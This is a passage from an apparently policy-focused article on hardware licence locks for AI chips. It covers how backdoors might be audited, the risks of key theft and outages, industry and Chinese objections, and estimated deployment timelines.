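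Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. The photographs can reveal a change that the factory made, because the chip would no longer match its design. Only the audit could find a backdoor that was already in the design, because the finished chip would still match.

If a factory had altered 1% of the chips, examiners would need to take apart about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, that would destroy $9 million worth of chips. The examiners would also have to recognise the change. One of Petrie's blocks uses about one two-millionth of an H100's transistors, and a backdoor could be much smaller.

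### The lock as a target

A lock also gives attackers a new way to harm lawful owners. Petrie's goals include preventing anyone from using the security blocks to halt approved chips, leak their data or alter their results.

In his design, a thief with the licence key could approve chips but not switch them off, because the blocks accept no "off" command. But if the issuer responded to the theft by abandoning that key, lawful owners' chips with the matching public key fixed in silicon would stop working permanently, because they couldn't accept licences signed with a new key.

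If a million $30,000 chips depended on one licence key, destroying every copy of the key would disable $30 billion worth of hardware. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in distant, well-guarded places. Each backup makes losing the key less likely but gives a thief another copy to steal, unless the issuer splits the key between places.

An attacker could also cut the chips' connection to the licence issuer. If a fleet renewed weekly licences only as they expired, with expiry times spread evenly, a one-day outage would stop about one chip in seven. Renewing three days early would prevent that. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback.

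The maker's firmware key is more dangerous if stolen. A thief could sign firmware that never accepts a licence, break into a data centre's network, install the firmware and demand a ransom. Rollback protection could make the damage harder to undo if the malicious version raised the rollback counter so that the chip refused all genuine releases. If a sealed accelerator is designed to destroy itself when opened, an intruder might only need to set off its sensors to destroy it.

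Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, makes the general case against building in such controls. It compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to give users strong encryption while keeping a way to read their messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the best-known one, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The chip was thus both a weakness in its users' security and a control that those users could defeat.

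CNAS had already answered part of this, writing that its plan needed no "secret monitoring of users or insecure 'back doors'". Owners would know that their chips needed licences, and several governments could share control of the licence key so that no single one could withhold approval. But openness doesn't remove the risk of theft or failure. Nvidia's parking-brake comparison is about the dealer's control over the car, which remains even if the driver knows about it.

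### Nvidia, its industry and Chinese officials

The chip industry also objects to measures much milder than locks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The industry wanted the government's standards agency to test the technology before Congress required it. A former congressional staff member quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* described Nvidia as the Act's biggest opponent.

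Representative Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the tracking was possible, but that he hadn't asked why the company wasn't adopting it voluntarily. Even if his account is right, it doesn't show that Nvidia thinks a licence lock is feasible.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. It requires some overseas cloud companies to use its monitoring software and plans to inspect equipment after delivery. It hasn't said what happens to customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software has no remote off-switch, which fits Nvidia's position in 2025, when it accepted optional software that customers control and rejected controls fixed in hardware.

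Chinese authorities suspect that such controls may already exist. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a slower accelerator made for the Chinese market. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions and claims by American experts that "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia's chips had matured. It published no technical finding about the H20. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

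Distrust of this kind has commercial consequences. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chinese officials also objected in July to the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November shipping rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*).

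Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues, who call fully automatic checking on the chip "unlikely to be feasible", partly because countries would see it as "a violation of sovereignty". He adds that the IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't switch off their nuclear plants. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's chip industry. A buyer who expects a lock has a similar reason to invest in domestic chips, and perhaps to start studying the lock as soon as the first chips arrive.

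### How long it would take

Petrie estimates that a firmware lock could be ready within months, but it would have the weaknesses described above. New hardware takes much longer. CNAS estimates 18 months to four years for development, and Ansari cites four more years for deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If makers began in January 2027, locked chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware, which would mean between late 2030 and late 2034 from the same start date.

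The number of chips already in use affects the result. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip after a certain date has a lock. If no old chips are retired, the unlocked share of computing power falls to 50% after one year, 25% after two and about 6% after four. If growth is only 50% a year, the unlocked share is still about 20% after four years.

Unlocked computing power falls only as old chips wear out. A lock introduced in 2030 would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025. It would limit what smugglers could add, and the old chips would matter less as newer ones became faster.

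Ansari warns that waiting is also risky, because requiring locks is effective only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. He thinks this period may last about as long as the development work. If Chinese factories caught up first, US law could still require locks on American chips, but buyers could choose comparable chips without them.

CNAS proposed building the security features into chips early and leaving them unused until governments need them. This would remove the four-year wait for new chips to spread, which is the longest part of most estimates. But it would confirm the suspicions of buyers who think American chips contain a hidden switch, unless the maker published how the features worked. It would also give attackers years to study the hardware before anyone relied on it, and a government might not discover that attackers had broken the lock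 until it first tried to use it.
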